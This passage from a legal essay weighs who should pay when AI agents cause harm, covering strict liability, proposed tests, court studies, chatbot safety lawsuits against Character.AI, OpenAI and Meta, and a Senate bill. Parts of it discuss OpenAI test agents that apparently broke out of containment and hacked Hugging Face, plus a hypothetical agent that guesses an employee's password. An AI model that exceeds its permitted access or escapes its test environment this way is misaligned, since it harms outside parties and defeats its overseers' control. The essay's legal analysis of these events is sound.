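Product liability is a poor fit, because OpenAI had not sold these experimental models to anyone. A closer precedent is *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which an English mill owner built a reservoir and the water burst into his neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held him liable although he had not personally been careless. American courts developed this into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. California judges decide whether an activity qualifies with an old list of six factors:

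- how great the risk is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable
- how valuable the activity is to the community

Under the factor about reasonable care, evidence that helps either side on one claim could hurt it on the other. If Hugging Face proves that ordinary precautions would have contained the agents, it has a good negligence claim but a weaker case for strict liability. If OpenAI shows that even the most careful lab cannot reliably contain such models, it may defeat the negligence claim but strengthen the case for treating its testing like blasting, which carries strict liability. The last factor would probably favour OpenAI, since testing models for dangerous abilities is useful and necessary. A court could reasonably decide either way.

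### A test written for AI agents

Scholars have proposed new tests partly because many laws depend on intent, and a machine may have none that the law recognises. In 2024, law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed an approach close to negligence law, in which courts would treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions and hold the people responsible for those systems to objective standards such as reasonable care.

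Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang go further with a test called "operational agency". A court would examine how the AI system operates and use what it finds as evidence of human fault. It would consider three features:

- Goal-directedness: how the system pursued its objective, as a stand-in for intent.
- Predictive processing: how far it could anticipate the results of its actions, as a stand-in for foresight.
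- Safety architecture: what limits people had built into it, as a stand-in for reasonable care.

The court would trace each feature of the system to the developers, businesses and users who shaped it, and divide responsibility among them without making the system a legal person.

For the Hugging Face attack, the court would ask what the agents were trying to achieve and who set that objective. It would check the agents' records for signs that they had predicted the effect on Hugging Face. It would also compare the test's isolation and monitoring with the models' known abilities. All three inquiries would focus mainly on OpenAI, because it was the developer, operator and user.

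| Approach | Question that matters most | Where responsibility would probably fall |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Did anyone intend the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers? | On nobody, unless staff knew and let it continue |
| Negligence | Did OpenAI test its models with reasonable care? | On OpenAI, if better precautions would have prevented the harm |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Is this kind of testing very risky even when a lab is careful? | On OpenAI regardless of its care, but only if a court extends the doctrine |
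| Operational agency | What did the agents pursue and foresee, and who built their limits? | Mostly on OpenAI |

Operational agency would fill the gap that the CFAA leaves, but filling a gap in a criminal statute calls for caution. A judge who substitutes a program's behaviour for a person's intent could convict people of something they never meant to do. Under the principle of lenity, courts should instead resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

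The test also depends on evidence that is hard to interpret, because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its behaviour. As in most multi-factor tests, the factors have no fixed weights.

A test like this should be most useful when several companies are involved. Suppose a travel agency hires a start-up's AI agent to find hotel prices, and the agent guesses a hotel employee's password and copies unpublished rates. The travel agency asked only for prices, the start-up told the agent to keep trying until it succeeded, and the developer of the underlying model had test results showing that the model sometimes guessed passwords.

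The CFAA might not apply to any of them, since nobody intended the break-in. Under the operational agency test, the court would look at the start-up's instruction and the developer's test results. But a negligence lawyer would ask for the same documents, and a California jury can already divide fault among several defendants by percentage. The new test might help the jury organise the evidence, but it would not obviously change who pays damages.

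## Which approach has been more predictable?

Operational agency is only a proposal, so there are no decisions under it to count. Researchers have counted decisions under several other tests, mostly by reading hundreds of opinions and recording what each judge wrote about each factor. No study appears to compare new tests with old doctrine directly. But the counts show how lists of factors work in ordinary cases, which is useful because the famous cases were often the hardest to predict.

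### Trademark lists

Most American trademark disputes depend on whether buyers are likely to confuse one company's name or logo with another's. Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for deciding this, from six in the Eighth and Tenth Circuits to thirteen in the Federal Circuit. These lists are evidence about multi-factor tests in general, because judges did not write them for any particular technology.

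Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, examined 331 opinions by federal trial judges from 2000 to 2004. A few factors decided the results. In practice, the trademark owner lost if the judge found that the similarity of the two marks did not point towards confusion, and won if the judge found that the defendant had acted in bad faith, whatever the other factors showed. Judges tended to "stampede" the remaining factors, scoring them to match the overall result.

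Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, a 2022 article, found that courts often analyse only a few factors or combine several into one. MLex describes a newer study in which a researcher named Reichert examined 4,000 opinions that the patent office's trademark board issued from 2000 to 2025. He concluded that "the rest is mere recital" if the marks and the goods are both similar.

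These shortcuts make the lists more predictable than they look, but mainly for lawyers who know about them. The Second Circuit had declared the defendant's intent irrelevant, yet a finding of bad faith decided cases there too, so a company that relied on the official statement of the law would have been misled.

Beebe also found that results varied significantly between circuits. Some of the differences between the circuits' lists of factors arose by chance. For example, the Second Circuit's list has included product quality since a 1961 case in which the defendant argued that it ran its business to high standards. The relevance of quality to confusion is unclear.

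### Fair use in ordinary cases

Beebe also tested fair use's reputation for being unpredictable. His first study, *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (2008), covered 306 opinions from 215 cases. *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions Updated, 1978-2019* (2020) extended the sample to 579 opinions from 435 cases.

Up to 2005, 33.8% of the appeals courts' majority opinions on fair use reversed the trial judge, and 14.1% drew a dissent. From 2006 to 2019, those figures fell to 27.3% and 6.8%. Beebe considers such rates ordinary for federal civil cases. He found no significant link between the results and the appointing president's party. The circuits did not differ significantly either when he counted only the last opinion in each case. This record is better than Scalia's objection to balancing would suggest.

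However, these figures mostly describe familiar disputes. In 2018, 18 of the 25 trial court opinions were about copied photographs. The data also end before the Supreme Court decided *Google v. Oracle* and before any court ruled on AI training. Consistent results in photograph cases do not guarantee consistent results in AI cases. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two judges in the same California court applied the same test in the same week and disagreed about pirated books.

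A judge's finding on the fourth fair use factor, market harm, is closely tied to the outcome, but a lawyer often has to advise a client before the judge has made it. In 169 opinions that gave a definite answer and survived any appeal, the judge found that this factor weighed against fair use, and Beebe reports that all but three of them rejected the defence. In *Kadrey*, the hard part was predicting whether a large number of competing books would count as market harm at all.

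### Did the lower courts guess right about Carpenter?

The best study of how courts handle new factors for digital technology is about police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Since 1967, a "search" has included intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in records they voluntarily give to a bank or a phone company.

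That exception could have removed protection from almost everything people do online. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a robbery suspect's phone location records, and held that obtaining seven days of them was a search. The Court did not set out a formal test, but it discussed several considerations:

- how revealing the records were
- how much data the police could get
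- how many people such surveillance could affect
- whether people really chose to share the data, or their phones did so automatically
- how cheap the surveillance was

The basic question, about expectations of privacy, was therefore old, while the factors were mostly new.

*The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) analysed all 857 federal and state judgments that applied *Carpenter* up to March 2021. Only 217 of them decided whether a search had occurred. Judges mentioned the amount of data in 116 of those, how revealing the data was in 93, and whether it was disclosed automatically or voluntarily in 61. All three factors correlated with the results. The number of people affected had almost no influence.

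Tokson found that 29 of the 217 decisions (13.4%) arguably resisted *Carpenter* by applying a strong version of the older exception. He concluded in *The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (2022) that the decision "appears to be workable in the lower courts". This mainly shows that courts followed *Carpenter*, and courts can follow a precedent while disagreeing about what it requires. Courts also avoided many of the difficult questions. Of 399 decisions that applied *Carpenter* in substance, 144 let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had relied in good faith on earlier law, without deciding whether there had been a search.

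The Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the bank. About two hours of location data from a Google service that users had to switch on led them to Okello Chatrie. His argument was weak on the factors that lower courts used most, because the police got little data and he had arguably chosen to share it. A majority of a three-judge appeals panel ruled against him for those reasons, and the full appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

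In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that there had been a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, thought the case for protection was at least as strong as in *Carpenter*. She held that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information the police obtain, so it did not matter that the location data covered only two hours. It also did not matter that users had to turn the location service on, since almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice.

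A lawyer who used Tokson's counts to forecast the result would probably have been wrong. Justice Barrett, who dissented, had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but thought it supported the police. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but would have reached it by treating the data as Chatrie's property.

The law on phone location data is now much clearer, because police no longer have to guess how many hours of tracking they can do without a warrant. Kagan rejected an hourly limit partly because it would "keep defendants and judges guessing for years to come". Justice Alito complained in dissent that the majority had announced "a new rule" requiring a warrant however brief the tracking. Kagan did leave room for emergencies, and she sent the question of whether the warrant in this case was valid back to the appeals court.

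The outcome for other digital records is harder to predict. Kagan wrote that the law relies on "guideposts" more than fixed rules, and Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. The decision also came after Google had moved the location data onto users' own devices in July 2025. Google says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant at issue in the case.

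### Two rulings on the same day

Most courts have not written new factors for deciding AI disputes. In *AI on trial*, a report for *Canadian Lawyer* magazine, Green (2026) counted 388 Canadian decisions from 77 courts and tribunals that explicitly mentioned AI between early 2021 and mid-2025. The decisions covered subjects including facial recognition, professional discipline and immigration. In a companion article, *AI law in Canada is evolving through familiar principles* (2026), Green found that courts were resolving AI disputes largely through existing law, especially on privacy, intellectual property and the review of government decisions.

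The published findings are good evidence of what Canadian judges do, but weak evidence that the results are predictable, because they do not measure whether different judges reached the same result on similar facts. The sample also included any decision that mentioned AI, even if AI was a minor part of the dispute. It leans towards immigration, since nearly half the decisions in 2022 and 2023 came from the Immigration and Refugee Board and the Federal Court.

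Two American rulings on whether someone has to hand over their conversations with an AI tool show how quickly old doctrine can produce uncertainty. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Showing a document to an outsider usually ends the privilege, but it ends work-product protection only if the document goes to the other side or becomes likely to reach it.

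On February 10, 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents a criminal defendant had made with a consumer version of Claude, partly because the company running the tool could potentially see what he typed. According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI Assisted Litigation Work Product*, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion the same day in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, holding that work-product protection covered a plaintiff's use of tools such as ChatGPT in her civil case. He reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so she had not disclosed anything to an adversary.

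The conflict is narrower than it looks. Only Rakoff ruled on attorney-client privilege. On work product, Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* emphasises that Heppner had made his documents without a lawyer's direction. Warner was representing herself, so she had no lawyer to direct her. Wilson Elser's *Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection* likewise attributes the different results to who created the material and why.

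But judges still disagree about material that a party prepares without its lawyers. Suppose a company's manager learns of a lawsuit and, without telling the company's lawyers, asks a chatbot to list the weak points in its case. The federal rule for civil cases covers material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyers, so the list could well be protected, and the Michigan judge's reasoning supports that. Under Rakoff's reasoning, the list could be unprotected because the manager didn't involve a lawyer. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's work-product ruling surprising.

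Commentators soon disagreed over whether a chatbot is more like a person or a tool. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company for courts, criticised *Heppner* in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defended the decision. Sunstein's account of analogy would predict this disagreement, because neither comparison is useful until someone explains what the old rule was meant to protect.

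### Why decided cases mislead

All these studies rely on decided cases, but people seldom litigate when both sides can see who would win. The studies can therefore miss many disputes whose outcomes were predictable.

Suppose two tests each govern 1,000 disputes. Under both, lawyers always predict the outcome of obvious disputes correctly but are right only half the time on close ones. All the obvious disputes settle, and half the close ones reach a judge.

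| | Clear test | Vague test |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious disputes | 950 | 600 |
| Close disputes | 50 | 400 |
| Disputes that reach a judge | 25 | 200 |
| Correct forecasts in decided cases | 50% | 50% |
| Correct forecasts in all disputes | 97.5% | 80% |

The two tests look equally unpredictable from the decided cases alone. The vague test produces eight times as many decisions, but a researcher can interpret that difference only by knowing the total number of disputes, and nobody counts those that end with a lawyer's letter.

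Easy cases can also create the opposite bias, making courts look more consistent than they are on difficult ones. Fair use is easy to plead, so defendants sometimes raise it with little hope of winning, and Beebe notes that good judges work through all four factors even for ridiculous claims. In the final opinions of his 435 cases, fair use succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 45% in a group of 60 opinions that devoted at least 40% of their words to it.

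Parties sometimes settle even when the law is unclear. Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated books while the law was very uncertain, because the possible damages were enormous.

### How the tests have fared

With those cautions, the main tests can be compared on agreement, reversal and lifespan.

| Test | New or old | Agreement between courts | Reversal or replacement | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
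| *Altai*'s three steps | New arrangement of old rules | Good, except on commands and interfaces | None | Since 1992 |
| *Zippo*'s sliding scale | New | Good at first, then poor | Some appeals courts rewrote or dropped it | Since 1997, with shrinking influence |
| *State Street*'s useful result | New | One court heard almost all appeals | The same court dropped it | 10 years |
| *Aerotel*'s four steps | New | Conflicting results in its last major case | UK Supreme Court abandoned it because of a treaty | 19 years |
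| *Alice*'s two steps | New | Poor among judges, better among examiners after guidance | None | Since 2014 for software |
| *Delfi*'s factors | New | Fairly good, helped by deference to national courts | None | Since 2015 |
| *Carpenter*'s factors | New factors, old question | Wide compliance, but a 7–7 split in *Chatrie* | Supreme Court rejected two limits for phone location data | Since 2018 |
| Fair use | Old | Ordinary until 2019, divided on AI training | Frequent reinterpretation | In the statute since 1976 |
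| Trademark confusion | Old | Varies by circuit | None | Lists trace back to 1938 |
| Copyright liability based on knowledge | Old | Broad acceptance by appeals courts | Supreme Court rejected it in 2026 | 55 years |
| Minimum contacts, applied online | Old | Poor | Ninth Circuit overruled its own precedent in 2025 | Since 1945 |
| Product liability, applied to apps | Old | Two California judges disagreed about the same apps | None yet | Too early to say |

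The old doctrines have lasted longer, but that comparison is biased against the new tests. *Carpenter* is only eight years old, so it could not have lasted longer, however good it is. The table also leaves out old doctrines that courts abandoned, such as the rule that a manufacturer owed a duty only to its immediate buyer.

Old doctrine has not clearly produced more agreement among courts than new tests have. Courts have disagreed about apps, online jurisdiction and AI training under old law, and about patents and websites under new tests. The knowledge test for copyright shows that broad agreement among appeals courts does not guarantee that a rule will last.

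### Higher courts and changing facts

The same test has sometimes been predictable in one setting and not in another, and whether the test is new or old cannot explain the difference. Fair use has been fairly predictable for photographs but hard to predict for AI training. Fourteen appeals judges split evenly under the *Carpenter* factors over phone location data in 2025, and the following year the Supreme Court gave the police a fairly firm rule.

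*Chatrie* suggests that review by a higher court matters, but the confusion after *Alice* shows that review is not enough by itself. Trial judges may also be slow to adopt higher courts' guidance. Beebe found lower courts still citing old Supreme Court remarks about fair use that the Court had repeatedly tried to replace. Review seems to help most when the higher court's answer depends on something people can check in advance. Police know whether they are asking for phone location records, and an inventor usually knows whether a patent application merely applies ordinary machine learning to new data. Predicting whether a judge will call an idea "abstract" is much harder.

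Predictability probably depends at least as much on stable facts as on the choice between new tests and old doctrine. Photographs raise much the same copyright questions each year, so lawyers can learn from earlier results. By contrast, changes in technology unsettled both the *Zippo* test and the market-harm factor in fair use.

Early results are likely to be hard to predict under either approach, because a new technology usually arrives with unsettled facts and no appellate decisions. A new test creates further uncertainty if it depends on a technical feature that may soon become universal. Results under an old doctrine are also uncertain because lawyers can argue over which analogy brings the technology within it.

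A dozen well-known tests are too few to separate these influences. In a better study, lawyers would forecast the outcomes of a random sample of disputes under both new tests and old doctrine, including disputes that later settled. Reinecke's experiment with 231 patent attorneys came closest, but it covered only one test and only cases that courts had decided.

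## Which approach has made AI and online services safer?

A predictable rule can still do little for safety. The rule from *Cox*, for example, is clear but gives internet providers little reason to act against piracy.

Nearly all the lawsuits that have plausibly made online services safer relied on old doctrines or general statutes, such as negligence and consumer protection law. This pattern is weak evidence against new tests, because courts wrote most of the well-known ones for subjects like copying and jurisdiction rather than safety. A more useful question is whether the lawsuits changed what companies did, and whether the legal theory contributed much to those changes.

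### How a lawsuit can change a product

A company may become more careful because it expects to pay damages, because a judge orders it to, or because it promised to in a settlement. Litigation can also reveal internal documents that embarrass the company or alert a regulator, and an insurer can demand precautions before it sells a policy.

Snap had offered its Speed Filter since 2013, despite crashes, lawsuits and years of bad publicity. In May 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the Wisconsin parents' claim proceed, and in June Snap announced that it would remove the filter. Snap said hardly anyone used it. The timing suggests that the ruling influenced the decision, since earlier bad publicity had not led Snap to remove the filter.

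Settlements can leave clearer evidence because the parties write down what will change. In March 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights groups that had sued under ordinary discrimination law. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. Researchers then showed that Facebook's own software still delivered some of these advertisements unevenly to men and women. In June 2022 the company settled with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system to reduce such differences for housing advertisements and to let an outside reviewer check it.

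Jurors in the trial of K.G.M.'s claims against Meta and YouTube saw a Meta document that read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens," according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Other plaintiffs and legislators can now use the document too.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in several steps after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death.

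| Date | Pressure on the company | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | On the same day, changes to its models for minors and reminders about time spent |
| December 2024 | A lawsuit by two Texas families | Three days later, a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| September and October 2025 | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill to ban them for minors | An end to open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 |

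The ban, the strictest measure, came five months after Judge Conway let Garcia's main claims proceed, but only a day after senators introduced their bill. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. The lawsuits probably caused the first two sets of changes, at least in part. They also contributed indirectly to the ban, because Garcia's case helped make companion chatbots a political issue. Conway's ruling alone should not get credit for the ban.

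### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published a post about its safeguards on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The post mostly described improvements OpenAI hoped to make, such as better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. OpenAI had probably started work on some of these before it saw the complaint. Dozens of state attorneys general had also written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit.

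OpenAI then introduced parental controls in late September. In October it reported that an updated model gave at least 65% fewer unsatisfactory answers in several kinds of sensitive conversation, by its own measure. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026, the same month California's companion chatbot law took effect. The lawsuit is probably one reason the September changes came so quickly, while the later changes had several plausible causes.

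Both companies announced changes on the day a lawsuit was filed, before any judge had decided whether a chatbot was a product. They seem to have responded to the publicity and the possibility of losing, not to a particular doctrine. But doctrine affects whether the threat of losing is credible. If Section 230 clearly covered a chatbot's own words, a similar complaint would have worried them less.

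### The locked ChatGPT account

A judge can sometimes act within days. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court for protection from a former boyfriend, who she said had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **April 8:** OpenAI suspended his account, when it says it first learned of the situation.
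- **April 9:** She sued.
- **April 13:** Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6, when he would consider a longer order. He also told it to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17.

The order therefore did not cause the suspension, but it stopped OpenAI from lifting the suspension. That could matter because the complaint alleged that OpenAI had restored the account before. In August 2025 its automated system reportedly deactivated the account over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and an employee restored it the next day. The complaint also alleged that OpenAI did nothing after the woman sent it a notice of abuse.

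Kahn could act quickly because the woman had identified one man and one account, and locking it barely burdened OpenAI. But the order was temporary, and locking an account does not stop its user from switching to another company's chatbot.

### New Mexico against Meta

New Mexico obtained much broader remedies, but its case took far longer. The state sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a general law against misleading customers. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

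According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors counted violations by asking how many minors had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The cheapest way to avoid another such penalty is to disclose the risks, but disclosure may not make the platforms safer.

In the second part of the case, which was about safety itself, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, decided in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the harm to children as the pollution. He drew on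 New Mexico cases about a dance hall, a horse corral and an unqualified man practising medicine. He also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, relying partly on the Snapchat case.

A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, hide "like" counts from them, restrict its chatbots, display warnings and improve its age checks, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order applies only in that state and sets no deadline for introducing the measures. Meta said it would appeal.

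If the order survives, it will be the clearest example here of a court making a company change its product. It also extends an old doctrine a long way. Biedscheid could cite precedents for ordering a polluter to build new equipment, but a monthly time limit for teenagers looks more like a rule a legislature or regulator would write.

Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, though the state had argued that such features kept teenagers using the apps compulsively. He reasoned that competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, Learned Hand held that a company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. Biedscheid was considering the remedy rather than fault, but his ruling still protects features because competitors use them too. A statute could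 avoid this problem by restricting all the companies at once.

### Would Meta notice the cost?

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* that the state had asked for $3.7 billion. The money may help children who are already ill, but it does not change Instagram.

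The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta's shares fell by half a percent after the August ruling (Ortutay and Yu, 2026).

But New Mexico has only about 0.6% of the US population. If every state won as much per resident, the total would be roughly $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit. Other states have different laws and some would lose, but a company planning its next product should consider possible later awards as well as the first.

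The size of an award is also very hard to predict. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that in October a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under the same Unfair Practices Act for misleading people about privacy and other matters. That is about 67 times the penalty in the child safety case. Meta has signalled that it will appeal, which the state's attorney general thinks could take three or four years. A penalty this large gets a company's attention, but when awards vary this much, it is hard to estimate how much money a particular precaution would save.

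### What have economists found?

In a 2022 study of how liability affects innovation, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined what happened after jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont usually won, but the lawsuits were expensive. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

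Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after this change, and found that implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices. They found no significant fall in patents on the materials themselves, for which implants were a tiny market.

The closest parallel in AI is a model developer whose customers build thousands of different products. If the developer has to pay for injuries from a small medical app, it may ban all medical uses. However, a model developer can often monitor how customers use its model, change the model or cut off a single customer, whereas DuPont could do little about Teflon already in someone's jaw. Patents also measure invention, not safety, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous.

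Other studies point in different directions:

- Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that higher liability costs went with more spending on research up to a point, and with less when the costs were very high.
- In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' liability reduced patenting of medical devices. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may have less reason to buy safer equipment.
- In 2021 they found that news coverage of radiation overdoses from CT scanners led to more patents on ways to reduce the risk. Publicity can therefore encourage safer design without a court ruling.
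- Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after some states limited malpractice damages.

The hospital study is the most direct evidence that liability reduces injuries. Hospitals have treated patients for a long time and keep detailed records, while AI companies change their products every few months and publish little about who gets hurt. Liability probably makes AI developers more careful, but nobody has measured how much.

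### What might an insurer demand?

An insurer can turn a vague duty of care into specific requirements. For example, before covering a medical chatbot, it might require an outside test of the chatbot's advice on drug doses, and charge less if the results are good. A small company may find such requirements easier to follow than court opinions.

The market for AI insurance is still young. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched in 2025 with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

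Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do less to reduce risk than their supporters claim. An insurer that pays for safety research cannot easily stop competitors from using the results, and it can often protect its profits by raising prices or excluding a risk. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. No published study appears to show that an insurer has made an AI product safer.

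### How can liability backfire?

A company that studies its own product may produce the evidence that defeats it in court. Biedscheid relied heavily on Meta's research, including a 2022 presentation that found signs of problematic use in 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram. Without that research, the state would have had less evidence. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had suppressed research on children in virtual reality, an allegation Meta denied.

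Monitoring creates the same problem, because a developer that doesn't monitor its users has no flags for plaintiffs to cite. The woman who sued over the locked account alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged the man months earlier. The Raines similarly alleged that it had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide.

A company can be liable for a danger it didn't know about but should have. Buick lost to Donald MacPherson because it had not tested the wheel, and the jury in K.G.M.'s case could find against Meta if Meta should have known of the danger. This rule works well for obvious dangers but less well for those that only an expensive internal study would reveal, because a plaintiff may never learn that the company could have done the study. Congress dealt with a similar problem in hospitals in 2005 by keeping certain safety reports out of most lawsuits. A law like that for AI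 testing would encourage companies to look for problems, but it could also hide the findings from people the companies had hurt.

A developer may also worry that fixing a product will look like an admission. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove that the earlier design was defective, but California's courts do in strict liability cases.

Liability can also lead companies to withdraw useful services. Before the August ruling, Meta warned that New Mexico's demands could force it to pull Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from the state, according to MediaPost's *Meta Warns It May Exit New Mexico*. The attorney general called this a "PR stunt". Eric Goldman told the Associated Press that Meta could leave, because a separate service for a small market may cost more than the market is worth (*Meta raises specter of shutting down service to New Mexico*, 2026). After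 the narrower August order, Meta promised to appeal and did not announce that it would leave.

Withdrawing a product is not always a loss. If teenagers' open-ended chats with a companion bot do them more harm than good, Character.AI made its service safer by ending them. When a product is valuable, a legislature can protect its suppliers from lawsuits while leaving others liable. In 1998, for example, Congress shielded most suppliers of implant materials but not the implant makers.

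### Courts and the first catastrophe

Most liability discourages carelessness by making a company pay after someone gets hurt. That is of limited use if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

A court can order a company to stop something before it causes harm, but the plaintiff needs strong evidence. In New Mexico, a judge can issue such an order if a nuisance is "highly probable", but if the danger is merely possible, the plaintiff normally has to wait and sue for damages. Someone worried about a new AI model may be able to show only a small chance of an enormous disaster.

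Litigation is also slow compared with AI development. New Mexico waited two years and eight months for its order against Meta, and the appeal is still to come. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had considered his parents' claims.

Another problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, its model has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance.

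| | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| For society | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | Yes |
| For the developer | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | No |

A developer that considered only its own liability would skip the precaution, even if courts worked perfectly. Requiring insurance would help only up to the policy limit, and no private insurer is likely to cover a trillion-dollar loss.

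Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let juries add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify. This could work while the developer still has money and the public is unharmed, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first. Another limit is that the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so a small accident could not support a huge award.

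Regulators can require tests or a licence before a company releases a model, so they do not have to wait for an accident. Courts have no general power to impose such requirements.

### The Senate's answer to rogue agents

The Hugging Face attack led senators to reconsider who should pay when AI agents break into computers. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts think current law may not cover rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). If those experts are right, relying on lawsuits could leave some victims unable to win damages from anyone.

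At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley argued that companies should be held responsible for the damage their AI agents cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he warned that hacking laws might not work where prosecutors must prove intent, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China.

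Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create civil and criminal liability, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable for recklessly deploying an agent that hacks. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

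The bill would fill much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to hack. The dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable, and nobody would need to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

At the hearing, Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His bill is milder than that because a careful developer would not have to pay, but it is also severe because it could make carelessness a crime. Criminal punishment is easier to defend for a company that ignores repeated escapes than for a small developer that misjudges what its model can do.

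Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

Even if Congress passes the Senate bill on AI agents, judges and juries will have to decide which precautions were "reasonable". They would probably borrow from negligence law, so the statute would still depend heavily on an old standard.
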